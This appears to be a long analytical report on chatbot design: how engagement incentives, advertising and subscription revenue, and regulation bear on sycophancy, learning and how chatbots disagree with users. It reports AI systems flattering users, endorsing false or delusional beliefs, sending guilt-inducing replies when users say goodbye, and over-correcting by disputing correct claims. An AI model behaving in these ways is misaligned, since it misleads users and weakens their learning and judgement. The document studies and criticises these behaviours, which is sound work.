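Reducing excessive engagement can make users learn less, and helping them learn can increase engagement. A company that rewards finished tasks instead of long sessions may end up with a chatbot that does students' homework in one reply. A tutor that asks for an attempt first will usually lengthen the session, and a limit on session length might cut it off just as the student begins to understand.

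Both kinds of use appear in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Participants who had the assistant write everything were the fastest and scored 39%. Those who repeatedly asked it to find their errors were the slowest and scored 24%. They sent between 5 and 15 messages but still left the thinking to the assistant.

A company could separate the two causes by testing four versions of one chatbot. Two would answer at once, and two would ask the user to try first. In each pair, one version would end its replies with an offer to continue. If users of the versions that answer at once score lower on unaided tests, with or without the offer, ready answers are the problem. If scores fall mainly in the versions that make the offer, the company should look at what happens during the extra time users spend with the chatbot.

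None of these trials measured whether students who learned less came back more often, so they can't show whether ready answers increase return visits even as they shorten each one.

### When the answer is all the user needs

Many people have good reason to want only the answer. A tourist who needs one sentence in Finnish is not trying to learn Finnish. A programmer who has used Trio for years loses little by letting an assistant write a routine part, because they can check the code themselves. A chatbot that responds to either of them with a guiding question wastes their time.

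Whether learning is worth the effort depends on how often the person will need the skill and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the coffee seller would need 30 minutes to learn to check a budget and values that time at $15. Suppose also that 2% of the chatbot's budgets contain an error that the seller would catch only after learning how. If an error costs $1,000, learning saves $20 per budget on average and pays for itself with the first one. If an error costs $50, learning saves $1 per budget on average, and the seller would have to make 15 budgets to recover the $15.

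Learning takes longer to pay off as chatbots improve. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, even the expensive mistakes cost only $2 per budget on average, and learning takes eight budgets to pay off. So for some everyday skills, people may reasonably decide to rely on the chatbot permanently, as many did with calculators for long division.

But people can't make this choice well if they misjudge what they are giving up, and the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did not know they had learned less. People also tend to discover that they lack a skill only when they need it, in an exam or when the software fails. Shen and Tamkin worry particularly about programmers whose job is increasingly to check AI-written code, because the assistant's users did worst at finding errors.

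A general chatbot shouldn't turn every request into a lesson. It can ask once per subject whether the user wants the result or wants to learn the method, and remember the reply. When a pupil is doing assigned practice, the purpose of the work is already clear, so the case for asking for an attempt before giving the answer is much stronger.

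## Designing disagreement that users will accept

People who open a tutoring chatbot expect some correction. Someone who asks about a quarrel, a political opinion or a business plan may only want to hear that they are right, and can close the window if the chatbot disagrees. A company that wants its chatbot to disagree when the facts are against the user needs to know how many users this will put off, and whether disagreeing in a different way would keep more of them.

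### Agreeing, challenging and default chatbots

Hall and Hart compared chatbots that agree with users and chatbots that challenge them in an experiment published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article on a Korean blog written with the help of AI, describes the results. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, another questioned it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

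People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one, so a company that keeps its chatbot's default settings may already be favouring agreement.

The experiment did not test what participants learned. People's sense that they have learned something is weak evidence that they have, as the phishing course and the Turkish mathematics trial both showed. Longer replies are better evidence of effort because they are something people did, but people can also write at length to defend a bad decision. The conversations concerned one kind of problem and happened only once, and nobody checked whether the participants later handled their relationships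 better. The trade-off Hall and Hart found is therefore between liking a chatbot and putting effort into the conversation.

Their paper's title asks whether AI makes people think less carefully or whether people's wish for validation makes AI that way. Lee says they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment fits that view but cannot establish it, because it compared finished chatbots, not how companies had trained them.

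### Arguing about politics in different ways

A chatbot can present the same objection harshly or considerately. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments that varied the chatbot's manner, run with 1,035 US adults in early 2025. Participants gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They wrote a few sentences on the issue where their view was most extreme, then sent at least six messages to a chatbot that they knew was an AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini and argued against them.

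The blunt version avoided any language that signals openness to the other person's view. A receptive version hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and did not flatly deny them. A third version added active listening to this, mainly by ending each message with a question. A control group chatted about firefighters.

The table shows the effects of the listening version in standard deviations, combined across both experiments.

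| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt version |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 | No significant difference |
| Warmer feelings towards people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of those people's character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | Not compared | 1.35 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | Not compared | 0.29 |

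The blunt version made views less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as the listening version, but people were far less willing to return to it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 91% of the people who used the listening version were more willing to return than the average user of the blunt one.

The listening version also raised intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one's own view might be wrong, by 0.26 standard deviations. People used more receptive language when replying to it, but this did not carry over to their replies to another participant on a different topic.

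Rathje and colleagues' experiments left open whether a chatbot could acknowledge people's concerns and still give them unwelcome arguments. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot did both, and its arguments were no less effective.

But neither experiment included an agreeable chatbot. They show that considerate disagreement is much more appealing than harsh disagreement, but a flattering chatbot might have been more appealing than either. Willingness to return was also only a rating that participants gave straight after a paid task.

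The change in people's views was also small, about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 by a rough calculation, and the difference between the groups was not significant in the first experiment alone. A less extreme view is not always more accurate, either. The chatbots argued against whatever the participant believed, so they would have moved someone with a well-founded opinion too. Hruschka and Appel chose issues on which they considered moderation desirable, and they warn against using such a chatbot to soften opposition to racism, for example.

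Only the first experiment included the receptive version without active listening. It left people feeling warmer towards their opponents than the blunt version did, but no warmer than the firefighter chat did. The comparison is too small to show how much the questions added.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports two US trials on the Ukraine war and immigration. In the first, talking to an AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. The second compared the AI with a fixed text and with human persuaders, who had a financial incentive to succeed. All three reduced polarisation by about 10 points, but people rated the AI conversations more enjoyable. This could matter a good deal outside an experiment, where people can decline to read an opposing argument.

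Disagreement can also damage trust in a chatbot. Hedrih reports that participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments tended to see the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. A company that asks users to rate fairness could therefore end up rewarding agreement. Hruschka and Appel's results suggest one remedy, because people were more willing to return to a chatbot that seemed aware of the limits of its knowledge. A chatbot that admits what it does not know, or acknowledges the user's sound points, may seem less adversarial.

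### Polite and direct correction

People may also resist advice that they know to be right. Psychologists call this reactance, a reaction against a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) studied reactance with 158 people who imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it corrected them in one of three styles.

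The direct chatbot told participants what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative, sometimes after saying that it respected their choice. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or a half-finished criticism, and then corrected itself. Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales and described in their own words whether they would change their plan.

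| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Answers that described a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 10.8% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 32.7% |
| Accidental slips | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22.1% |

Some people became more attached to their plan when the chatbot was direct. One participant wrote that its advice "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Others called it bossy and did not want to talk to it again.

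Many people found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had suggested. The chatbot that made slips was more surprising. Some participants compared it to a sarcastic friend, but others found it rude or doubted its competence. Participants gave all three styles about the same ratings for how much a message made them stop and think.

The direct messages in the study, such as "You should not buy a new larger television", were orders without reasons, so the study does not show that directness itself fails. The coffee seller who hears "eight months at $5 is $40, so you lose $20 per customer" gets a direct statement they can check. The participants were also judging imaginary plans, and Cox and colleagues did not observe what anyone ate or bought afterwards. Still, a polite suggestion was three times as likely as an order to produce a stated change of plan, which is a good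 reason to leave the decision to users.

### What a company or a user can change

The easiest change is to add an instruction to the system prompt. De la Rosa and Madisetti of Georgia Tech, whose simulation Lee also describes, ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs, using 16 scenarios drawn from clinical practice. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Also having the model check its answer before sending it increased the reduction to 77%.

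If a model affirmed 40 delusions in 100 conversations, the instruction would bring this down to about 10, and the self-check to about 9. The instruction accounts for most of the reduction, while the check makes every answer slower and more expensive. De la Rosa and Madisetti acknowledge that they did not test the method on real people or show that it prevents harm. Their simulated users could not be offended or switch to another chatbot, so the main commercial cost is still unknown.

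Training against sycophancy could change a model's behavior more deeply. Making a model colder is not enough, since cold training did not reliably improve accuracy in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warmth. The study also did not ask users what they thought of the colder versions. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty targets only agreement with false beliefs, so it need not make a model colder, but it has not yet been tried in training.

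Users can also ask for the other side's view. Lee recommends that they ask first for the strongest objection to their own opinion, or list the options without revealing which one they prefer. The second method withholds the information the chatbot would need to flatter them. The coffee seller, for example, could present the budget as a stranger's and ask whether to invest. Nobody has measured the effect of these suggestions. Lee also points out that people can skim a token objection and carry on as before, and that hiding a preference is hardest when a problem is emotional.

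Asking for evidence on both sides may work better than asking for a rebuttal, because random examples helped people more than contradictory ones in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

A chatbot can avoid false confidence by stating how sure it is. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. The paper recommends making such warnings more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot.

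A warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it expresses doubt about all 100, the user knows only that any answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it expresses doubt about 20, including 8 of the wrong ones, a doubtful answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and a confident one a 2.5% chance. Selective warnings help only if they are well calibrated, and a sycophantic model may stop giving them when the user sounds sure.

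The last option is to let users set how much the chatbot challenges them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information. But Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them.

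Both findings could be right. A person may want a frank adviser in general but not while describing a quarrel, much as a user's reflective and impulsive sides want different things in Kleinberg and colleagues' account. If so, a company should ask users to choose the setting at a calm moment, such as when they open an account, and keep it until they change it. Lee would go further and make the chatbot less ready to agree by default in conversations about personal problems or important decisions. A company could test both ideas by randomly assigning the default and recording how many people switch, how soon, and whether they had just been discussing something painful.

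### Which users notice flattery and which want it

A setting helps only people who realise they need it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studies how people recognise sycophancy, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025.

Many users noticed stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of a reply. Others tested the chatbot. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed ideas with weak business logic and found that it supported those too. Some asked the same question from the opposite side to see whether the answer would change, pretended to be someone else, or compared the reply with those of Claude and Gemini. People also gave the chatbot a critical persona or phrased their requests as commands to get franker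 answers.

Tests that use a deliberate mistake or a reversed question are the most informative, because they show whether the chatbot's agreement depends on the facts. Stock compliments are easier to spot but less important, since a chatbot can drop them and still select evidence that favors the user's view. Users can also misjudge a model. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that later versions became too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI withdrawing its April 2025 update for sycophancy.

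Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy. They counted words automatically in posts they had found through keywords, so the figure does not describe ChatGPT users in general. They also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. Sycophancy could both support these users and put them at risk, and Noshin and colleagues argue against removing it altogether. *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (Caddy, 2026) also describes people who love the praise, including one who calls it sycophantic but enjoys the "dopamine hits".

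The strongest sign of demand is users' reaction to losing GPT-4o. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its successor in August 2025, and users protested when the company fully retired GPT-4o in 2026. The people affected were only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, so strong demand for a particular model can come from a small, atypical group.

The people who protested may have missed GPT-4o's humour, its writing style or a working routine they had built around it, rather than its flattery. Not everyone found GPT-5 frank, either. One Reddit user with health anxiety complained that it agreed with everything and supplied frightening statistics about illness on request. To find out what people missed, OpenAI could have offered former GPT-4o users two versions with the same style and warmth, only one of which corrected their mistakes. If users were equally content with both, the company could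 have kept what they valued without the sycophancy.

### Contradicting users who are right

Instructing a model not to agree too readily is meant to reduce sycophancy, but it may also make the model more reluctant to agree with people who are right. The Georgia Tech simulation could not have revealed this effect, because all its simulated users held delusional beliefs.

Suppose 1,000 users each make a claim, and 700 of them are right. All the figures here are invented.

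| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 60% of 300 | 15% of 300 |
| Agrees with users who are right | 95% of 700 | 75% of 700 |
| False claims endorsed | 180 | 45 |
| True claims disputed | 35 | 175 |
| Total errors | 215 | 220 |

The instruction has cut sycophancy by 75%, about as much as in the simulation, but the chatbot makes slightly more mistakes than before. If only 400 of the 1,000 users were right, the same instruction would halve its mistakes, from 380 to 190. So an instruction that suits a service for people with delusions could make a general assistant worse.

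The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Endorsing a plan to stop taking medication can be far more harmful than questioning a correct sum, so a company may reasonably accept some unnecessary disagreement about medicine. It should still count how often the model disputes true claims, because people who are right but lack confidence are the most likely to back down, and they would end the conversation knowing less than before.

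A model can also overcorrect and become too harsh. Hruschka and Appel warn that their blunt chatbot could leave people more hostile to their opponents than a chat about firefighters would. Lee notes that someone who needs comfort after a bad day may find a chatbot that starts with objections accurate but cruel. A chatbot can comfort someone without endorsing their claims, for example by acknowledging that a break-up hurts without judging who caused it.

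### One message and four replies

A single message can show how these failures differ. Suppose the coffee seller has cut the advertising cost and writes: "I'm down to $30 a customer, so I make $10 on each one. With 100 new customers a month, that covers the $1,500 rent." The first claim is right, because eight months at $5 still comes to $40. The second is wrong, because 100 customers at $10 bring in $1,000. The chatbot could reply in four ways:

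- **Flattering:** "Brilliant! You've turned this business around, and the rent is sorted. Shall I write the announcement?"
- **Blunt:** "No. 100 times $10 is $1,000. You're $500 short."
- **Receptive:** "Cutting the advertising cost worked, and you do now make $10 per customer. 100 customers would bring in $1,000, though, which leaves you $500 short of the rent. Which would be easier to change, the number of customers or the rent?"
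- **Needlessly contrary:** "I doubt you make $10 on each customer, since advertising always costs more than people think. And $1,000 won't cover the rent."

The first two columns of scores follow from the arithmetic. The last column is a prediction from the experiments on agreement and manner, and nobody has tested these replies.

| Reply | Accepts the correct claim | Corrects the wrong claim | Likely wish to use the chatbot again |
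|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Yes | No | High |
| Blunt | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Receptive | Yes | Yes | Fairly high |
| Needlessly contrary | No | Yes | Low |

A sycophancy test that includes only the wrong claim passes the last three replies, so it doesn't distinguish the contrary reply from the receptive one. Testing the correct claim as well separates those two. The blunt and receptive replies are then equally accurate, and a company could choose between them by comparing how many users return.

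The contrary reply is harder to detect when it sounds prudent. Advertising costs do sometimes rise, and a chatbot with evidence of this should mention it. Here the chatbot offers only a general suspicion, and a seller who believes it might abandon a correct figure. A reviewer should therefore check whether each objection gives the user something to verify.

None of these scores measures what the seller has learned. The blunt and receptive replies both give the seller the result of the multiplication, and a seller who wants to learn to check a budget might gain more from a hint. The company could test for learning two weeks later by giving the seller a new budget with one correct claim and one wrong one, to check without the chatbot. A seller who has learned to check will accept the correct claim and reject the wrong one, while one who has only learned to distrust good news will reject both.

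## Checking the incentives created by advertising, subscriptions and law

Even if a company knows how to correct the coffee seller without driving them away, it may earn more by flattering them. That depends partly on how the company makes money, because an extra message brings in revenue under some business models and loses money under others.

### How each source of revenue rewards use

Every message uses computing power. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* estimates that OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing power in 2025, when the company took in $20 billion.

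The table shows how much a company would gain or lose each month on two users if each message cost half a cent to answer. The light user sends 200 messages and the heavy user 5,000. These figures, the subscription and the price per message are all invented. The advertising rates, $0.002 of revenue per query in 2026 and $0.041 in 2030, are forecasts by the research firm eMarketer, reported in Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* (2026).

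| Source of revenue | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising at the 2026 rate | −$0.60 | −$15 |
| Advertising at the 2030 rate | +$7.20 | +$180 |
| Subscription of $20 a month | +$19 | −$5 |
| Payment of 1 cent per message | +$1 | +$25 |

At the 2026 rate, advertising doesn't cover the cost of answering, so the company has no reason to prolong a conversation to show more ads. At the 2030 rate, the heavy user becomes the most valuable customer in the table. A promise not to maximise time spent would therefore cost this company nothing in 2026 but a great deal in 2030. If messages cost less to answer, the promise would start to cost the company money sooner.

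eMarketer does not expect this growth to come from heavier use. It forecasts that annual revenue per user will rise from $3.50 to $60, which works out at about 1,750 queries per user in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030. The forecast depends on earning more from each query.

The incentive to prolong conversations also depends on how advertisers pay. ChatGPT's first ads cost about $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. At 6 cents a view, OpenAI earns more whenever a conversation has room for another ad. An advertiser who pays per click pays nothing for ads that people ignore. New Street Research had assumed about $5 a click but now thinks this may be too high, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). At $5, one click earns about as much as 83 views, so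 a two-minute conversation that ends in a click can be worth more than a very long one that doesn't.

Payment per click gives the company less reason to take up a user's time and more reason to influence what the user decides. Suppose the coffee seller asks how to find customers more cheaply. The best advice may be to ask existing customers to recommend the service, since asking is free. A reply about email marketing tools could also be accurate, and it is much more likely to lead to a click.

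Flat subscriptions create almost the opposite incentive. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and rarely uses the chatbot, but people who stop using a product tend to cancel it. The company wants subscribers to return often enough to renew without using more than they pay for, so it sets limits. When OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026, subscribers using its GPT-6.2 Astra model began to reach their limits 40% faster, so an allowance that had lasted seven days now lasted five. The correction could push heavy users to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Subscribers who buy credits pay for each additional use.

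Many software developers pay per use, so the company earns money on every request, including those users make because the first answer was wrong. But these customers see the bill and can compare it with a competitor's.

Under a workplace contract, the employer pays for the chatbot and the employees use it. Flattering employees earns the vendor little if the employer judges the product by the quality of their work. But the employer may not mind if staff can no longer do the work alone, as long as the chatbot stays available. Some contracts charge per employee and others by use. In December 2026, OpenAI offered California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and a 50% discount on usage, according to a news item alongside EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's income from those agencies would then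 depend on how much their staff use it.

Companion subscriptions have the most direct link to attachment, because people are paying for the bond. A user who makes new friends or gets over a break-up may cancel, so the company can lose money when a user's life improves. But a longer session doesn't in itself earn the company anything under a flat subscription. The guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied add messages the company has to pay for, and they made people more inclined to quit. A companion company funded by flat subscriptions therefore has a commercial reason to stop using such replies.

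### ChatGPT's first year of advertising

OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more widely accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate from them and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
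- Users can turn off personalisation, and an ad-free option will always exist.
- OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The pilot began in the United States on 9 February, with ads below the answers. It covered adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. OpenAI excluded accounts it predicted belonged to minors and kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. The post's "Long-term value" paragraph does not repeat the pledge on time spent, but the post refers readers to the January principles, so the omission doesn't amount to a withdrawal.

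ChatGPT's advertising had an annualised run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the run rate had reached $1 billion by 31 August and that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. In October the ads reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

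Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the run rate had passed $2 billion in November and reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday. She warned against drawing strong conclusions from one day of heavy shopping. The $2 billion figure is about 4% of the $50 billion a year that OpenAI was then earning from all sources.

Advertising may affect far more people than that share suggests. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), so at least eleven out of twelve use the version that can carry ads. But Similarweb and Graphite estimated in the autumn that ads reached only 43% of eligible users in the United States.

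### Revenue as the main measure

On 3 December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. He called weekly users a proxy that still has to be converted into revenue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). The company expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in this year and plans to go public in 2027.

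Return visits, which OpenAI defended in August 2025 as evidence of usefulness, are thus no longer the company's top priority, but neither is trust. In its August 2026 post on advertising, OpenAI called protecting users' trust "our North Star". Three months later Brockman used the same phrase for revenue. The two statements can be reconciled, since the first concerned the advertising programme and the second the whole business, and Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Still, the January principles rank trust above revenue, so employees who have to choose between them now have conflicting instructions.

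Discounting means that revenue counts for less the later it arrives. Suppose a flattering version of a chatbot earns $10 per user in the first year and $4 in the second, because disappointed users leave, while a frank version earns $7 and then $8. The frank version earns more in total, $15 to $14, and is still worth more at a discount rate of 10% a year. Above a rate of one third, the flattering version is worth more. At 50%, for example, the second year's revenue is worth a third less, which makes the flattering version worth about $12.67 and the frank version about $12.33.

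Brockman's memo advises planning most projects around six months because "two years is an eternity in AI", which suggests a high discount rate. Strömberg and colleagues followed Chinese students and found that the full loss in entrance exam scores took about two years to appear. Judging a project on six months of revenue would miss most of a loss like that.

### What the pledges cover and what outsiders can check

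Anyone with a free account can check whether OpenAI labels its ads and keeps them out of conversations about depression. It is much harder to check whether its answers are independent of advertising, because a company could train a chatbot to favour a product without any single answer showing it. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users have no access to the training data or fine-tuning that would reveal this.

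Outsiders could still look for patterns by asking the same questions on a free account and an ad-free one. This would show whether the answers differ, but not whether advertising had influenced a model that both accounts use. A better test would use the fact that brands began advertising at different times. Adthena, which tracks online ads, counted 1,082 brands advertising on ChatGPT in June and 6,333 in August. A researcher who had recorded ChatGPT's recommendations throughout could check whether it mentioned brands more often after they started to advertise, compared with similar brands that had not. A rise would call for further investigation but would not prove a breach, because a brand might also become better known for other reasons in the same month.

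A chatbot's answers can favour no advertiser and still help the company sell ads. If ChatGPT ends a reply to the coffee seller with "Would you like to compare grinders?", it has favoured no brand, but the next message will suit an ad much better than a discussion of rent would. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system uses a language model to work out what users intend over several turns of a conversation. More turns give such a system more to work with. To check whether advertising shapes answers in this way, an auditor would need to know whether the company trains or selects models on any signal that depends on ad revenue. Outsiders should already be asking for the same kind of record about user ratings.

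The pledge on time spent is narrower than it sounds because it does not mention return visits, which also create opportunities to show ads. The daily and weekly usage targets reported by The New York Times are compatible with the pledge.

OpenAI says the pilot had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that these have "remained strong" since, but it hasn't published them. Even if it had, they would be limited evidence, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and often called it objective.

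Newer products make it harder to separate answers from ads. In September OpenAI began testing agents that businesses sponsor, and the pledge about ChatGPT's own answers does not settle what such an agent may say. In December it extended "dots" to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A dot is an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things. OpenAI does not use information held by a dot to target ads but has not ruled out ads in it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. When an assistant chooses the product, an ad at the bottom of the screen is of little use, and an advertiser would rather pay to influence the choice.

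### Hitzig's objection and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how it builds and prices its models, and resigned the week the pilot began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, available from DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She objects that the company is building a business with strong incentives to override the rules on ads later, though she does not consider ads immoral and expected the first ones to follow the rules. Facebook once promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies, but over time it weakened that control and abandoned the votes.

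Hitzig also thinks advertising is more dangerous in a chatbot than elsewhere, because people have told chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, believing that nobody had anything to sell them. No tools yet exist to detect manipulation based on these disclosures.

OpenAI responds that ads fund access for people who can't pay. Sam Altman made this argument while accusing Anthropic of selling an expensive product to "rich people". AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports his claim that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the entire United States. Wider access also matters for knowledge building, because people can't learn from a frank chatbot that costs $200 a month if they can't afford it.

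Hitzig accepts this and rejects the choice between ads and exclusion. She proposes three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI for work people used to do could pay a surcharge that funds free access, much as American telecom companies pay towards rural phone lines.
- A company could carry ads under a board with independent experts and users' representatives, whose decisions on the use of conversations would bind it.
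- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records.

In November 2026, a surcharge of only about 4% on everything else OpenAI sells would have replaced its advertising revenue. Replacing that revenue gets harder with time. OpenAI has reportedly projected $102 billion from ads in 2030, twice its total revenue now, and a company that has planned around that much money will find it difficult to give up. This supports Hitzig's view that rules should bind the company early.

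Her evidence that engagement has already corrupted the product is weaker. She infers from press reports that OpenAI pursued daily users, "likely" by making its models more flattering. The sycophantic update of April 2025 came nine months before OpenAI announced any ads. Growth and subscriptions already gave OpenAI enough incentive to seek users' approval, so a ban on advertising would not have prevented the update.

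OpenAI's argument also has a weak point, which appears in the December memo. Brockman promised to keep the free version, but he told staff that if the same spending could bring either more users in one region or more future revenue in another, they should favour the revenue (Mint, *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, 2026). He added that revenue pays for making new capabilities cheaper later. That may be true, but it means that access now depends on revenue, whereas in January OpenAI had presented advertising as a way to widen access.

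### A fall in daily use

Apptopia, which estimates app usage, found that the average daily user spent 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT on 2 March and 20.6 minutes on 11 May, a fall of 18%. Time fell by 14.5% among the most active 10% of users. Digiday, which published the figures, notes that they do not show a direct link to the ads.

The fall doesn't show that ads drove people away or that OpenAI keeps its promise not to maximise time. The figures have no comparison group, and during those weeks students were nearing the end of term and rival companies were competing for the same users.

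The average can also fall even if nobody uses the product less. If 100 people spend 25.2 minutes a day and 30 newcomers join who spend 5 minutes, the average drops to about 20.5. The top 10% would then include more people, some of them less active, so its average could fall too. A company can try to raise time spent and fail, so a lower figure is weak evidence of what it was trying to do.

OpenAI could measure how ads affect usage by withholding them from a randomly chosen group of free users for a year. If it also compared what users with and without ads had learned or bought, the experiment could test its pledge that ads don't influence answers.

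### Anthropic's case against advertising

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and sponsored answers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who sleeps badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create a reason to maximise time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it, and that nobody yet understands well how the goals developers set for a model translate into its behaviour.

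This argument against advertising is sound but incomplete, and the GPT-4o update supports its last part. The post's claim that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer is too strong. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gains when people renew and, where customers pay by use, when they use more. It also advertised its decision during the Super Bowl, making the absence of ads a selling point. In the post, Anthropic leaves room to revisit the decision and promises to explain any change.

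Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's instructions for the model, that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user and that Claude should weigh a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with that.

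This comes closer to knowledge building than a pledge about time spent, because it distinguishes a user who wants an answer from one who wants to learn. But the same document calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success" and says the model may not always behave as intended. Although Claude has never carried ads, Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of its conversations about relationships.

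### Practice at other companies

Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes. Google sells ads in its search engine's AI answers, but Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans to put them in the Gemini app.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The chatbot can therefore earn advertising money without showing ads itself. If a user mentions a new coffee business, Meta can use that information to sell targeted ads in its other apps. Longer conversations give Meta more information about the user.

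xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. One of them, Ani, kept a score that rose as the user pleased her and unlocked more intimate behaviour. That is an engagement mechanism by design, whatever the source of revenue. Character.AI moved in the other direction. After lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and so gave up a group of its most active users. The decision shows that a company can accept a loss of engagement, though it took legal and public pressure to bring it about.

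### What the laws require

Most of the new laws on chatbots govern what companies tell users and how they respond to a crisis. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement that operators take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use.

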